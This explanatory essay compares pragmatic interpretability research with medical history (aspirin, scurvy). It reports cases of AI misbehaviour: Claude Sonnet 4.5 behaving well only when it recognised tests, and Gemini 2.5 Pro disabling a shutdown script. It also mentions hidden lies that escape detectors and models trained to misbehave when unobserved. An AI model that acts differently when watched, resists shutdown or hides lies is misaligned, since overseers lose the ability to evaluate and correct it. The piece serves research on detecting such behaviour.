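The team's leading example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing safety tests, because it had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When the researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that distinguished tests from real use, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) emphasises that the direction came from simply comparing activations on contrasting prompts, and that years of more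 ambitious work had contributed nothing to it.

The team had learned the same lesson from its own research. It spent much of 2024 making SAEs reproduce activations more accurately, without knowing what the added accuracy would be useful for. When it tried SAEs on practical tasks, they helped researchers discover things they hadn't expected in a model, but simpler methods such as probes were better for detecting or changing concepts that researchers could already name.

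Sometimes the simplest way to test an explanation of a model's behavior is to change the prompt. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. They rewrote the prompt to give shutdown priority, and the model always complied. This was a good test of the explanation because a model trying to avoid shutdown might have ignored the new wording.

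Critics worry about what this approach leaves out. One commenter on the DeepMind team's post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be for. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods take more resources than ordinary prompting but have to beat it on the same tasks, so research survives by passing that test rather than by producing understanding. The team replies that a proxy task can measure understanding, for example by testing a prediction. It accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It also warns that people can overfit to a proxy. For example, a lie detector that recognises only open admissions in a model's reasoning could get a perfect score on the proxy task but miss every model that hides its lies.

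Doctors have often used treatments before understanding how they work. They prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. They had good evidence that it worked, and waiting to learn how would have helped nobody. A drug's success also does not confirm its proposed mechanism. The cancer drug OTS167, for example, kills cells that lack its supposed target.

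The history of scurvy shows why knowing the mechanism can still matter. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave six different treatments to 12 sailors with scurvy, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. The Royal Navy began to issue lemon juice widely in 1795, and the disease almost disappeared from its ships. Many doctors thought the acid prevented scurvy. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, which are just as acidic but contain much less vitamin C. Few people noticed the difference, because steamships had made voyages too short for scurvy to develop. Then scurvy broke out on a British Arctic expedition in 1875. In 1918 Harriette Chick's group in London found that lime juice gave about a quarter as much protection as lemon juice.

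The navy could not judge from a treatment's past success which changes were safe, because the treatment had worked without anyone knowing what in the lemon mattered. AI companies change their models far more often than the navy changed its fruit. The direction that Anthropic subtracted may represent "this is a test", or something that accompanied tests in the prompts, and a later model may recognise tests in another way. If the method stopped working, a model that recognised the test would again show no misbehaviour, and researchers could not distinguish it from a model that behaved well. They could guard against this by trying the method on a model they had trained to misbehave only when it believes nobody is testing it.
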